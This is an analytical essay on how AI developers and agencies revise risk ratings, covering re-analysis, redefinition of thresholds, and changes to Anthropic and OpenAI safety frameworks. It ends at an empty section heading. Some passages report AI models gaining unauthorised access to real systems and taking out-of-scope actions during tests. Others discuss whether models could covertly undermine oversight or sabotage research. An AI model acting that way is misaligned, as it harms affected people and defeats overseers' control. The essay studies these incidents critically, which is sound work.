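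Garber's proposal has its own problems. Once every physicist knows the derivation, the connection is old evidence too. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with finding flaws in Garber's arguments, and the 2022 paper says that there is still no agreed way to deal with logical omniscience. The disagreement is about how to represent this kind of learning in a formal theory, and hardly anyone thinks that physicists were wrong to be impressed by Einstein's calculation.

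### Probabilities that change through thinking alone

The statistician I. J. Good noticed the difficulty well before Glymour. He argued that some probabilities change through thinking alone, and called them "evolving" and later "dynamic" probabilities. A chess player who studies a position for ten minutes may go from giving White an even chance to being almost sure that White will win, even though the board has not changed and she already knew the rules. Likewise, someone who has not computed the millionth decimal digit of pi can reasonably give each digit a probability of 10 percent, but should be nearly certain of one after running a program to compute it.

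Scott Garrabrant and colleagues formalized this idea in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market in bets on mathematical statements. A bet on a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so its price works as a probability. Each day a theorem-prover publishes more proofs, traders buy and sell, and the market sets new prices. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

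This condition implies that the prices obey the ordinary laws of probability in the long run. It also means that a statement can have a sensible price before anyone has proved or refuted it. If the distant digits of pi show no pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, a bet on any particular value for one of them will cost about ten cents. If a computer can easily generate a series of provable statements, their prices approach a dollar before the proofs are found. So a reasoner can change her probabilities without observing anything and still follow a strict rule against systematic error.

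This algorithm is far too slow to run on a real risk assessment. Its way of updating beliefs is also not very transparent, by the 2017 paper's own account. An observer can see that a price moved without being able to tell which reasoning moved it, which would be a serious fault in a published rating.

Conservation of expected evidence applies, at least roughly, to further thinking as well as to new evidence. An assessor may be sure that a re-analysis will change her risk estimate, but she shouldn't expect the estimate to rise or fall on average.

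### Allowing for a mistaken argument

A developer can also change its mind about how far to trust its own reasoning. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg consider what happens when an expert argues that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Their main case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. The argument gives a probability of harm on the assumption that the argument is sound. The overall probability also has to allow for the chance that it isn't:

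P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose Heron's developer has an argument that, if sound, puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent. If the argument is unsound, the developer would put the chance at 5 percent. With 95 percent confidence in the argument, the developer's overall estimate is about 0.3 percent (0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%). If that confidence falls to 80 percent, the estimate rises to about 1.1 percent (0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5%). The estimate has more than tripled, although the argument's own conclusion is still 0.1 percent.

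| Confidence that the argument is sound | Overall risk | Share of the risk from the argument being unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.149% | 34% |
| 95% | 0.345% | 72% |
| 80% | 1.08% | 93% |
| 50% | 2.55% | 98% |

At 95 percent confidence in the argument, most of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so a more reassuring conclusion would help very little. If the first term fell from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the total would still be 0.25 percent.

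Ord and his co-authors distinguish between failures in an argument's underlying theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the calculation. One of their examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released about two and a half times as much energy as its designers had predicted because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert. An AI risk assessment can also fail by leaving out a route to harm that no one has thought of. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe anyone understood the space of such risks deeply. It claimed only that the routes it had analysed, and others like them, covered the vast majority of the risk.

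The probability of danger if the safety argument is unsound is the hardest figure to estimate. The argument's conclusion may still be true, so the assessor has to fall back on the estimate she would have made without the argument, which may be little more than a guess. She also has to check that the first term, which covers the case where the argument is sound, doesn't already include a margin for error, or she will count the same doubt twice.

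An assessor needs a reason for doubting an argument, such as a step that turned out to be weaker than it looked or a record of similar arguments that failed. She also has to apply the formula to alarming arguments as well as reassuring ones. These two requirements keep her from justifying any rating she likes by professing enough doubt. Suppose an alarming argument, if sound, implies a 30 percent risk, and she would say 2 percent without it. If her confidence in the argument falls from 60 percent to 40, her estimate should fall from 18.8 percent to 13.2. She would be misapplying the formula if she doubted only the reassuring arguments.

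### The CIA and the origin of COVID-19

On 25 January 2025 the CIA said that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. Until then it had said that it lacked the information to choose between them. The FBI and the Department of Energy already favoured a laboratory accident, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural transmission, most of them with low confidence.

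The CIA disclosed little beyond the conclusion. It described its confidence as low, said that both origins remained plausible, and promised to consider any credible new information. The Associated Press and the *New York Times* both reported that the finding did not come from any new intelligence. The *Times* added that the analysts had based it partly on a closer look at conditions in Wuhan's high-security laboratories before the outbreak. If that account is right, the agency, like Heron's analyst, went back to material it already had and gave part of it more weight.

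The change may also have been much smaller than it sounded. An analyst who moves from 48 percent to 55 percent has hardly changed her mind, but the public statement goes from "we can't say" to "more likely". According to the *Times*, William Burns, the director under President Biden, had told the analysts to take a position and did not mind which. An analyst who had thought 55 percent all along could then have reported the laboratory as more likely without changing her estimate, only because she needed less confidence to give an answer. That would be closer to redefinition than to re-analysis.

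The dispute over motive began at once. The CIA released the finding two days after the Senate confirmed John Ratcliffe as its director. Ratcliffe had argued for years that the virus came from a laboratory, and had said he wanted the agency to take a position. Critics thought the analysts had given him what he wanted. Officials defending the agency said that the analysts began the review under Biden and finished it before Ratcliffe arrived, and that his only decision was to publish it. People who favoured the laboratory theory also suspected the agency's motives. In 2023 two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives said that a CIA officer had accused the agency of offering analysts money to abandon that theory. The CIA denied paying analysts to reach particular conclusions.

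If the officials' chronology is right, the timing of the announcement is good evidence of why the finding came out in January, but weak evidence of why the analysts reached it. The lack of new intelligence doesn't show bad faith, since a second look at laboratory conditions could reasonably move someone from undecided to slightly better than even odds. But the CIA never published its reasoning. Outsiders argued about Ratcliffe because they could not check whether the analysts had previously given laboratory conditions too little weight or were now giving them too much.

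### Anthropic's misalignment rating in 2026

Anthropic has published much more of its reasoning about misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Its risk rating barely changed for most of a year, though the qualifying wording did. In October 2025 Bowman and colleagues described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, called it "very low but not negligible". In April the company rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

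Anthropic had already based the April wording partly on how strong it thought one argument was. It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but the model was also far more capable and people used it with less supervision, so any misbehaviour could do more harm. One reassuring argument was that earlier models had shown no sign of dangerous hidden goals and the new one had been trained similarly. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, though it did not think these errors were dangerous at that level of capability.

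On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this happened in tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. On 4 August AISI reported a further incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI's testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In both sets of tests the models ran without their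 usual cyber safeguards.

Ten days after AISI's report, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August Risk Report. It cited the incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The company said its arguments still supported "very low", but that it had become more uncertain.

Anthropic can consistently rate the risk higher than "very low" even if its arguments support "very low". The arguments give the risk on the assumption that they are sound, and under the unsound-argument formula the rating should also cover the case where they are not. If the incidents made Anthropic less sure of its arguments, it could keep their conclusion and still raise its estimate of the total risk.

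The structure of the August argument makes this reading plausible. *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes through it claim by claim. Anthropic divides naturally arising misalignment into kinds it has already seen, unknown kinds that would appear in most situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular contexts. For each, it multiplies three factors: roughly, how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the company is to fail to stop it. Much of the case depends on the claim that models probably can't undermine the company's oversight without leaving traces. If that claim is right, the absence of worrying signs is good evidence that nothing is wrong.

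Doubt about a shared premise like this one affects every factor that depends on it. Anthropic's ratings are verbal, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose each of the three factors has a one in ten chance if models can't act covertly and a one in two chance if they can. The product is 0.1 percent in the first case and 12.5 percent in the second. If Anthropic's confidence that models can't act covertly fell from 99 percent to 95, the overall risk would more than triple, from about 0.2 percent to 0.7. Few people would notice a four-point drop in confidence if it were expressed in words.

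The incidents gave Anthropic some reason for doubt. According to the LessWrong post, the company had become less confident in one supporting claim after a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The claim was that severe misalignment of the kind researchers have produced deliberately would be unlikely to arise by accident, and easy to spot if it did. Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's tests when it published the report. Unread transcripts alone are no reason to raise an estimate, because they might be reassuring, but AISI had already published the main facts, which were bad news.

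The August revision was mostly a change with new evidence. The arguments may have stayed the same, but Anthropic had learned of incidents that affected how much it should trust those arguments. The revision would count as a change without new evidence only if "evidence" meant direct signs that a model was heading for catastrophe.

Some of the evidence was new only in the sense that nobody had read it. Anthropic found the three July incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts in its own records. In August, while assembling files for METR, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had called that model's risk "very low but not negligible" in February, when the evidence was about a month old. The incident still counted as new evidence in August, because an assessment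 can only change once someone learns a fact. But the company could have known about it in February, and that matters when judging the earlier rating. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

The two ratings also cover different things. The February report covered sabotage by the models of that time, while the August report covered "misalignment in high-stakes settings" for Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. In April Anthropic said it would probably assign a higher risk to a much more capable model that behaved like Mythos Preview. The April assessment also left out routes to harm that depended on outside use, because only selected customers had access. The August report added two of these routes, in which a model undermines research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Anthropic named the incidents as its reason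 for the new rating, but some of the increase could have come from the change in what was rated.

Anthropic may also have kept the same overall estimate and chosen the higher rating as a precaution. Its public explanation fits this about as well as it fits a higher estimate. Readers could tell which happened if the company had said what probabilities "very low" and "low" stand for, and whether it rates by its central estimate or by the top of its range.

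In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed it up as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low. Those two judgements are compatible. Suppose a reviewer has only 50 percent confidence in an argument that puts the risk at 0.1 percent, but thinks the risk would be just 1 percent if the argument failed. Her overall estimate is 0.55 percent, which she might well call low. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its reasoning but are much less able to check its facts, so METR's agreement is useful mainly as a check on Anthropic's inference.

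Mowshowitz found parts of the same document alarming, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he called it a moderately positive update overall. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected the company to disclose so many of them. He became less worried about Anthropic even though the company had become more worried about its models. Both responses could be correct, because they concern different claims and started from different expectations.

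### Telling re-analysis from rationalisation

Rationalisation is reasoning to support a conclusion someone has already chosen for another reason. It can look just like re-analysis in print, and the person doing it may not realise they are rationalising. Four tests help to distinguish the two, and none requires knowing what the person was thinking.

An assessor who has changed her mind should be able to name the step in her reasoning that changed. Heron's analyst can say that she no longer counts a novice who ran out of time as one who would have failed. Others can then check the records and dispute that specific change. A statement such as "On reflection, we now judge the risk to be higher" gives them nothing to check. The CIA's statement was of this kind, although American intelligence analysts have a written duty to explain changes in their judgements. Anthropic did better in August, because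 readers could see from its numbered claims where confidence had fallen.

In the first version of its April report, Anthropic said it believed it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later, it revised the report to claim only an achievable path to "significant improvement", and only for the kinds of failure it had identified in Mythos Preview. The report's changelog describes the narrower scope as a clarification but omits the larger retreat, from keeping risks low to significant improvement.

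An analyst should also apply the new step to other cases. If running out of time doesn't count as failure for novices with Heron, it doesn't for the twenty who had only a search engine either. If most of them were also stuck on the installation when the afternoon ended, the trial is weaker evidence about how much Heron helps than the analyst thought. The same goes for trials of the company's earlier models, whose ratings may now be too low as well. Anyone who gives more weight to conditions in Wuhan's laboratories should ask how many laboratories elsewhere had similar conditions and no outbreak. If the 2026 incidents weaken the inference from "we saw nothing" to "nothing was there", they also weaken it for Anthropic's February rating.

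This test guards against overfitting. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* warns that people may fit a theory too closely to facts they already know, and so overestimate how probable the theory made those facts. An analyst with a few hours can nearly always find some feature of twenty records that fits the conclusion she prefers, but a rule based on that feature will often do badly on the next twenty.

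She should also be able to show that the re-analysis could have moved the rating the other way. Einstein's work on Mercury clearly meets this standard. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso had done the same kind of calculation with an earlier version of his theory, and got 18 arcseconds instead of 43. The method had already given a wrong answer, which made the right answer in 1915 more impressive.

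A review that looks for errors in only one direction fails this test, even if every error it finds is real. Suppose Heron's 2 percent estimate depends on five separate judgements, each as likely to have made it too low by a factor of 1.5 as too high by the same factor. Correcting all five will on average leave the estimate about where it was, but a reviewer who looks only for reasons to worry will typically find two or three errors and raise the estimate to between 4.5 and 6.8 percent. Three corrections are enough to move Heron from "low" to "moderate". Heron's analyst should therefore look as hard at the four novices who succeeded as at the sixteen who failed, since one of the four may have got a hint from the staff. It also helps if she writes down what she will check before she knows how the result would affect the rating.

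The fourth test is whether the assessor disclosed the pressures on her at the time. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic called its models' intrusions "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the episode in a list of criticisms of the company, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that it could have been handled better, according to Mowshowitz. There was a good argument for withdrawing the statement, because the misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet better than it explains what they did there. But the company was also under pressure in both directions. It had reasons to prefer the milder reading, since it was trying to influence AI legislation and preparing to sell its shares to the public in 2026, and public criticism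 of the incidents pushed it towards the harsher one.

Pressure doesn't show that a judgement is wrong, and an assessor with no stake in the answer can still reason badly. Disclosure helps readers decide how carefully to apply the other three tests. METR's October review, for example, states that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part, that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but altered none of their conclusions. The reviewers might still have softened their first draft because they knew about the veto, but readers know enough to consider that possibility.

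## Changing a threshold or category instead of the judgement

A developer that wants a lower rating for its model can change what the rating means instead of arguing that the model is safer. Redefinition changes the meaning of a rating, category or threshold without any change in belief about the world. The developer might move the cut-off between two ratings, change which harms or attackers it counts, or stop rating some kind of harm.

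The rating is *D*(*e*), where *e* is the estimate and *D* is the definition that turns it into a word, and redefinition changes only *D*.

### Rating two models under two definitions

Heron's developer now estimates an 8 percent chance that novices will use Heron to carry out at least one attack costing more than $10 million within a year, and calls this risk "moderate". Shortly before releasing a successor, Heron 2, it decides that attacks of this size are too common to belong in a policy on severe risks. It raises the minimum to $50 million but still calls a risk "moderate" starting at 5 percent.

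| | Old definition (over $10 million) | New definition (over $50 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | 8%, "moderate" | 2%, "low" |
| Heron 2 | 16%, "moderate" | 4%, "low" |

If the developer rates each model only under the definition in force at its release, customers will see "moderate" for Heron and "low" for Heron 2. They will probably conclude that the new model is safer, although it is twice as dangerous under either definition. If the developer publishes all four ratings, customers can read down a column to compare the models and across a row to see how the new definition affects a model's rating. The developer should also publish the percentages, because both models are "moderate" in the first column even though the risk doubled.

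Three cells are not always enough. Suppose Heron 2 is much better than Heron at small break-ins but worse at large ones, so its figure under the new definition is 1 percent instead of 4 percent. The risk has doubled under the old definition but halved under the new one. A customer who could not survive a $10 million loss should be more worried than before, whatever the new rating is.

Filling in the extra cells often takes little work, because the developer already has the old model's test results and only has to compare them with the new wording. It's harder when the new definition depends on something nobody measured, but the developer can then leave the cell empty and explain why.

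A redefinition doesn't make customers' networks any safer, though it may well be an improvement, since $10 million may have been a poor choice.

### OpenAI's shorter list of risks

The beta version of OpenAI's safety framework tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

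OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", which it had introduced in the same document. It did not argue that its models had become less persuasive. A tracked risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means that nobody could cause the same harm with older tools, such as those of 2021. A slow decline in the quality of public debate, however serious, would have trouble meeting several of these criteria. OpenAI thought many of the problems with persuasion needed society-wide solutions. In the meantime, it would rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

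Fortune (2025) reported the objection that this made mandatory testing for disinformation risks voluntary. It also pointed out that a persuasive chatbot is not necessarily dangerous, since researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's reason for the change is coherent, but it is hard to tell whether the criteria led OpenAI to exclude persuasion or whether it chose the criteria to fit that exclusion. OpenAI also created a second tier, "Research Categories", for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological risks there and left persuasion out of both tiers. An assessment under the new framework therefore has no entry for persuasion, and readers could mistake the gap for a finding of low risk. OpenAI could have prevented this by rating its next model for persuasion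 on the old scale once more.

The company also removed the ratings "low" and "medium", which had played no operational part in its work, leaving only two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". If a new model would have moved from "low" to "medium" on the old scale, the public now sees no change.

Another addition affects how OpenAI responds to a rating, not the rating itself. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". According to Fortune, this line drew criticism too. But OpenAI said it would make an adjustment only if it rigorously confirms the rival's release, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

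These conditions prevent OpenAI from changing its safeguards quietly, but may still allow a large change. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective than the rival. It is also easier to argue that an adjustment adds little to the overall risk when rivals already cause most of it.

### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard sets out how well the company must protect a model's files from theft. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed which attackers the standard covers. The earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (roughly, skilled employees acting for a foreign state). The new wording excludes "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called this "a minor revision". Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model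 for which it activated its ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. For weapons, it was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. That was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft, and only a few employees could steal the model's files. For automated research, it was mainly concerned that AI systems would sabotage work inside the company, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal a model.

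The argument about weapons is reasonable, although one thief could pass a stolen model on to many users. The argument about research is weaker, because a less careful developer or a hostile government could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. The exclusion also appeared to cover any employee with access to systems that process the model's files, and Anthropic had not published how many employees had that access. Outside criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account, so the exclusion might weaken protection against them too.

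The timing made people suspicious. Anthropic could have made the same arguments in March, when it last revised the policy, but it made them just before a release that depended on the standard. One explanation is that its security met the new standard but not the old one. Another is that people study a rule most closely when they are about to apply it, in which case honest corrections would also come shortly before releases.

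To distinguish these explanations, readers would have needed only one cell of the four-cell table, the one showing whether the protections in place when Opus 4 was released met the old standard. If they did, the change made no difference to that release. Anthropic's reasons in the change log concern whether the exclusion was sensible and don't establish whether the protections met the old standard.

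### Replacing an expert instead of helping one

In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and it printed the old and new versions side by side in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. It also reworded its threshold for automated research twice that year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | "threat actors (for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams)" | "a well-resourced team", for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
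| What the model does | "significantly help" them create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing one |
| How much harm could follow | "catastrophic damages far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | Consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" |

Under the new wording, the team must be able to use the model to do the whole job, from design to dissemination, without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have needed. Anthropic called the change a "clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" in the system card, but used a more accurate word in the policy's log, where it wrote that it "revises" the threshold to track the threat better.

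The new threshold is harder to cross in one respect, because a model could help an expert team significantly, such as by halving the time it needs, without replacing anyone on it. Mowshowitz accepted that the main scenario could reasonably be one where scarce expertise is no longer a barrier, but worried that Anthropic would now look only at that scenario. The new threshold is easier to cross in another respect, because the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. A model could therefore cross either threshold without crossing the other.

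Anthropic did much of the work needed to fill in the four cells. It said its arguments for clearing past models under the old threshold would also apply to the new one. This is plausible for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had cleared because the model was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad. These limitations would hold it back under either wording. The new model, Opus 4.8, was weaker overall, so Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold either. Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Mythos Preview at predicting how RNA sequences would function, but worse on most of the other tests. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, without the trials and expert testing that need human participants.

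The two definitions are more likely to give different results for stronger models. Even for Opus 4.8, Anthropic was uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons development by people who already had the expertise. The old definition used such people as its example, but speeding up their work is not enough to meet the new one. By August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic had reported that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The old test was whether a model could "significantly help", but it also required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, so the report doesn't prove that these models would have met it. Because they might have, the old-definition cell for these models is the most important of the four.

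### What twelve frameworks commit developers to

Outsiders can examine these changes because OpenAI and Anthropic published logs of them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked at twelve companies' policies and found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They argue that an observer can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a retreat without a log and stated reasons.

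They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so comparing a young industry with older ones does not fully explain the low scores. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20 percent and the best available practices would have earned 75 percent.

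These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may be more or less careful than its documents suggest. The study also checked for the presence of commitments more than their quality, and its scoring involved judgement. But the wording is what matters for redefinition. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. A developer can redefine "severe" by applying it more leniently to the next model, without editing its policy. A vague framework could therefore look more stable than a precise one whose owner records each amendment.

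Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine makes precise commitments more credible, but also gives developers a reason to avoid them.

### The dispute over loosening a rule

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it also dropped its general commitment to pause, which was a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It now commits to delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic still promises some protections whatever its rivals do, including at least its ASL-3 safeguards at the chemical and biological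 thresholds, as GovAI points out. But it turned some of its former commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which it will promote but doesn't promise to follow alone.

People who defend this kind of change argue that developers write their rules with incomplete knowledge. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not require those safeguards. It also found that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so it changed the interval to six months. Defenders argue that if a developer could never correct such mistakes, it would protect itself by setting weak rules from the start.

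The scores only partly support this argument. Anthropic amended its policy three times before the study and still scored highest, so a company can amend its framework without making it empty. But all twelve developers were largely free to amend their voluntary rules, and most wrote vague ones anyway, so the freedom to correct a strict rule is evidently not enough to make a company adopt one.

The opposing argument is that a commitment matters only when the company would rather not keep it. If a developer revises a rule whenever it becomes hard to follow, the rule is just a forecast of what the developer will want. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), wrote that the old safety levels were meant to make Anthropic keep its promises, or at least admit that it had broken them. The new policy calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and he thought a company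 could always convince itself that it had one if enough was at stake. He disagreed with Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who believed that the policy still served its original purposes, which included pushing the company to develop safeguards and testing practices that others could adopt.

The change to the testing interval supports both sides. Anthropic doubled the time allowed to six months and disclosed in the same announcement that it had finished its latest tests three days after the old deadline. Six months may be the better interval, but the company reached that conclusion after missing the earlier deadline.

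The timing of the February rewrite is harder to judge. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, with careful developers pausing while reckless ones carry on, had not yet arisen. But two weeks earlier it had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, which would have brought further requirements. Someone who objects to last-minute changes should prefer that a company loosen a rule early, before a particular release depends on it. However, acting early doesn't reduce the loss to people who had relied on the promise, and Mowshowitz said that many had done so when making important decisions.

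### A higher burden of proof and a delay

By August, Mowshowitz had set out a position between the two. He accepted that rules that can never be loosened can never be strict either, but thought developers should need a much better reason to loosen a rule, especially when a pending event would test it. He also thought they should be willing to accept some real disadvantages from rules they have come to think are mistaken.

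A pending release should raise the burden of proof for loosening a rule, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 30 percent of a developer's rules are too strict, and the developer proposes to loosen these 90 percent of the time, whether or not a release depends on them. Suppose it also proposes to loosen sound rules 10 percent of the time when nothing depends on them, and 60 percent of the time when they are holding up a valuable release. The rule would then be too strict in about 79 percent of the proposals made when nothing depends on it, but in only about 39 percent of those made when a release does.

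| When the developer proposes to loosen a rule | Rule is too strict | Rule is sound | Chance that loosening is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing pending | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 79% |
| Release pending | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 39% |

The developer might give the same argument in both cases, but it is more likely to be wrong than right when a release is pending. If an independent reviewer approves 90 percent of justified changes and 20 percent of unjustified ones, the reviewer's approval raises the chance that a change is justified from 39 percent to 74 percent, close to what it would have been with no release pending. The reviewer also rejects one in ten justified changes, which the developer then has to drop or argue for again.

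Delaying looser rules reduces a developer's temptation to weaken a sound rule for the sake of a pending model. The developer could apply stricter rules at once, but looser ones only to models it starts training after publishing the change. Loosening a rule would then not help the pending model, so the developer's proposals should be nearly as trustworthy as those it makes when no model is pending. Anthropic currently promises only to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. A fixed waiting period of a few weeks would be simpler, but a company that releases a model every two months nearly always has one pending, and could time its amendments around the wait.

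In two of the cases above, the delay might have been only a small burden on Anthropic. Anthropic says the arguments it used to clear earlier models worked under both versions of the weapons threshold, so it could have judged Opus 4.8 by the old one. If the protections for Opus 4 already met the old security standard, keeping that standard for one more model would have added no burden. If they didn't, Anthropic would have had to improve them or postpone the release, as the standard was meant to require. A developer that calls a revision minor should therefore find the delay easy to accept.

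The delay works less well in an emergency. If a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards, a developer that wants to respond can't wait until it has trained its next model. OpenAI's clause states the exception in advance, so using it doesn't require a new rule. Anthropic could have done something similar in February by keeping its commitment to pause and specifying what evidence about its rivals would release it from that commitment. The hard part would be agreeing on who decides whether the evidence is good enough, since the developer would again be judging its own case under pressure.

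A delay also wouldn't stop a company from permanently giving up a commitment once it had finished with its current models. The company could also repeal the delay, unless someone outside it had the power to refuse. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but neither has to find that a looser rule is as safe as the one it replaces. Some laws require developers to give reasons for amendments, which makes a bad reason easier to criticise but doesn't stop the company from acting on it.

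## Declaring a threshold met on the strength of a forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's own progress. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. In November, the company declared the threshold met, citing mainly what it expected from future models. The threshold matters because, as METR warns, extreme and risky abilities could emerge suddenly if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

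### What counts as a doubling

Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and nobody argues that Anthropic has such a model. The dispute is over the second, a doubling of the pace of progress, which Anthropic defines as two years of baseline progress in a single year.

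To find the baseline, Anthropic considers both the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to the research and the fastest extended progress it has observed under those conditions. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will bring even greater acceleration. The company has to "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast can be enough.

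Suppose Heron's developer has a similar rule. Its best model's score on an index of ability used to rise by 10 points a year, so the threshold is 20 points a year. The best model scored 100 a year ago, 103 nine months ago and 118 today. That is a gain of 18 points, so the developer has not observed a doubling. But in three months it expects to have a model that scores 124. The gain over the year ending then would be 21 points, so the developer expects a doubling. If AI is a large enough part of the cause, the developer has met the threshold today.

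Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling what each researcher gets done, which is why Anthropic's April clarification of the phrase was important. Cotra (2026) explains the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better algorithms. If each normally supplies half of it and training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights these equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic and did not see the unredacted report.

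Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She thinks the figure today may be nearer ten, because each improvement is harder to find than the last and Anthropic has been using them up faster. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff at Anthropic told METR that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Even if both reports were double the true figure, the staff would have passed a test of doubled productivity with Mythos 5, well before most observers thought that progress had doubled.

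### From a staff survey to a factor of 1.97

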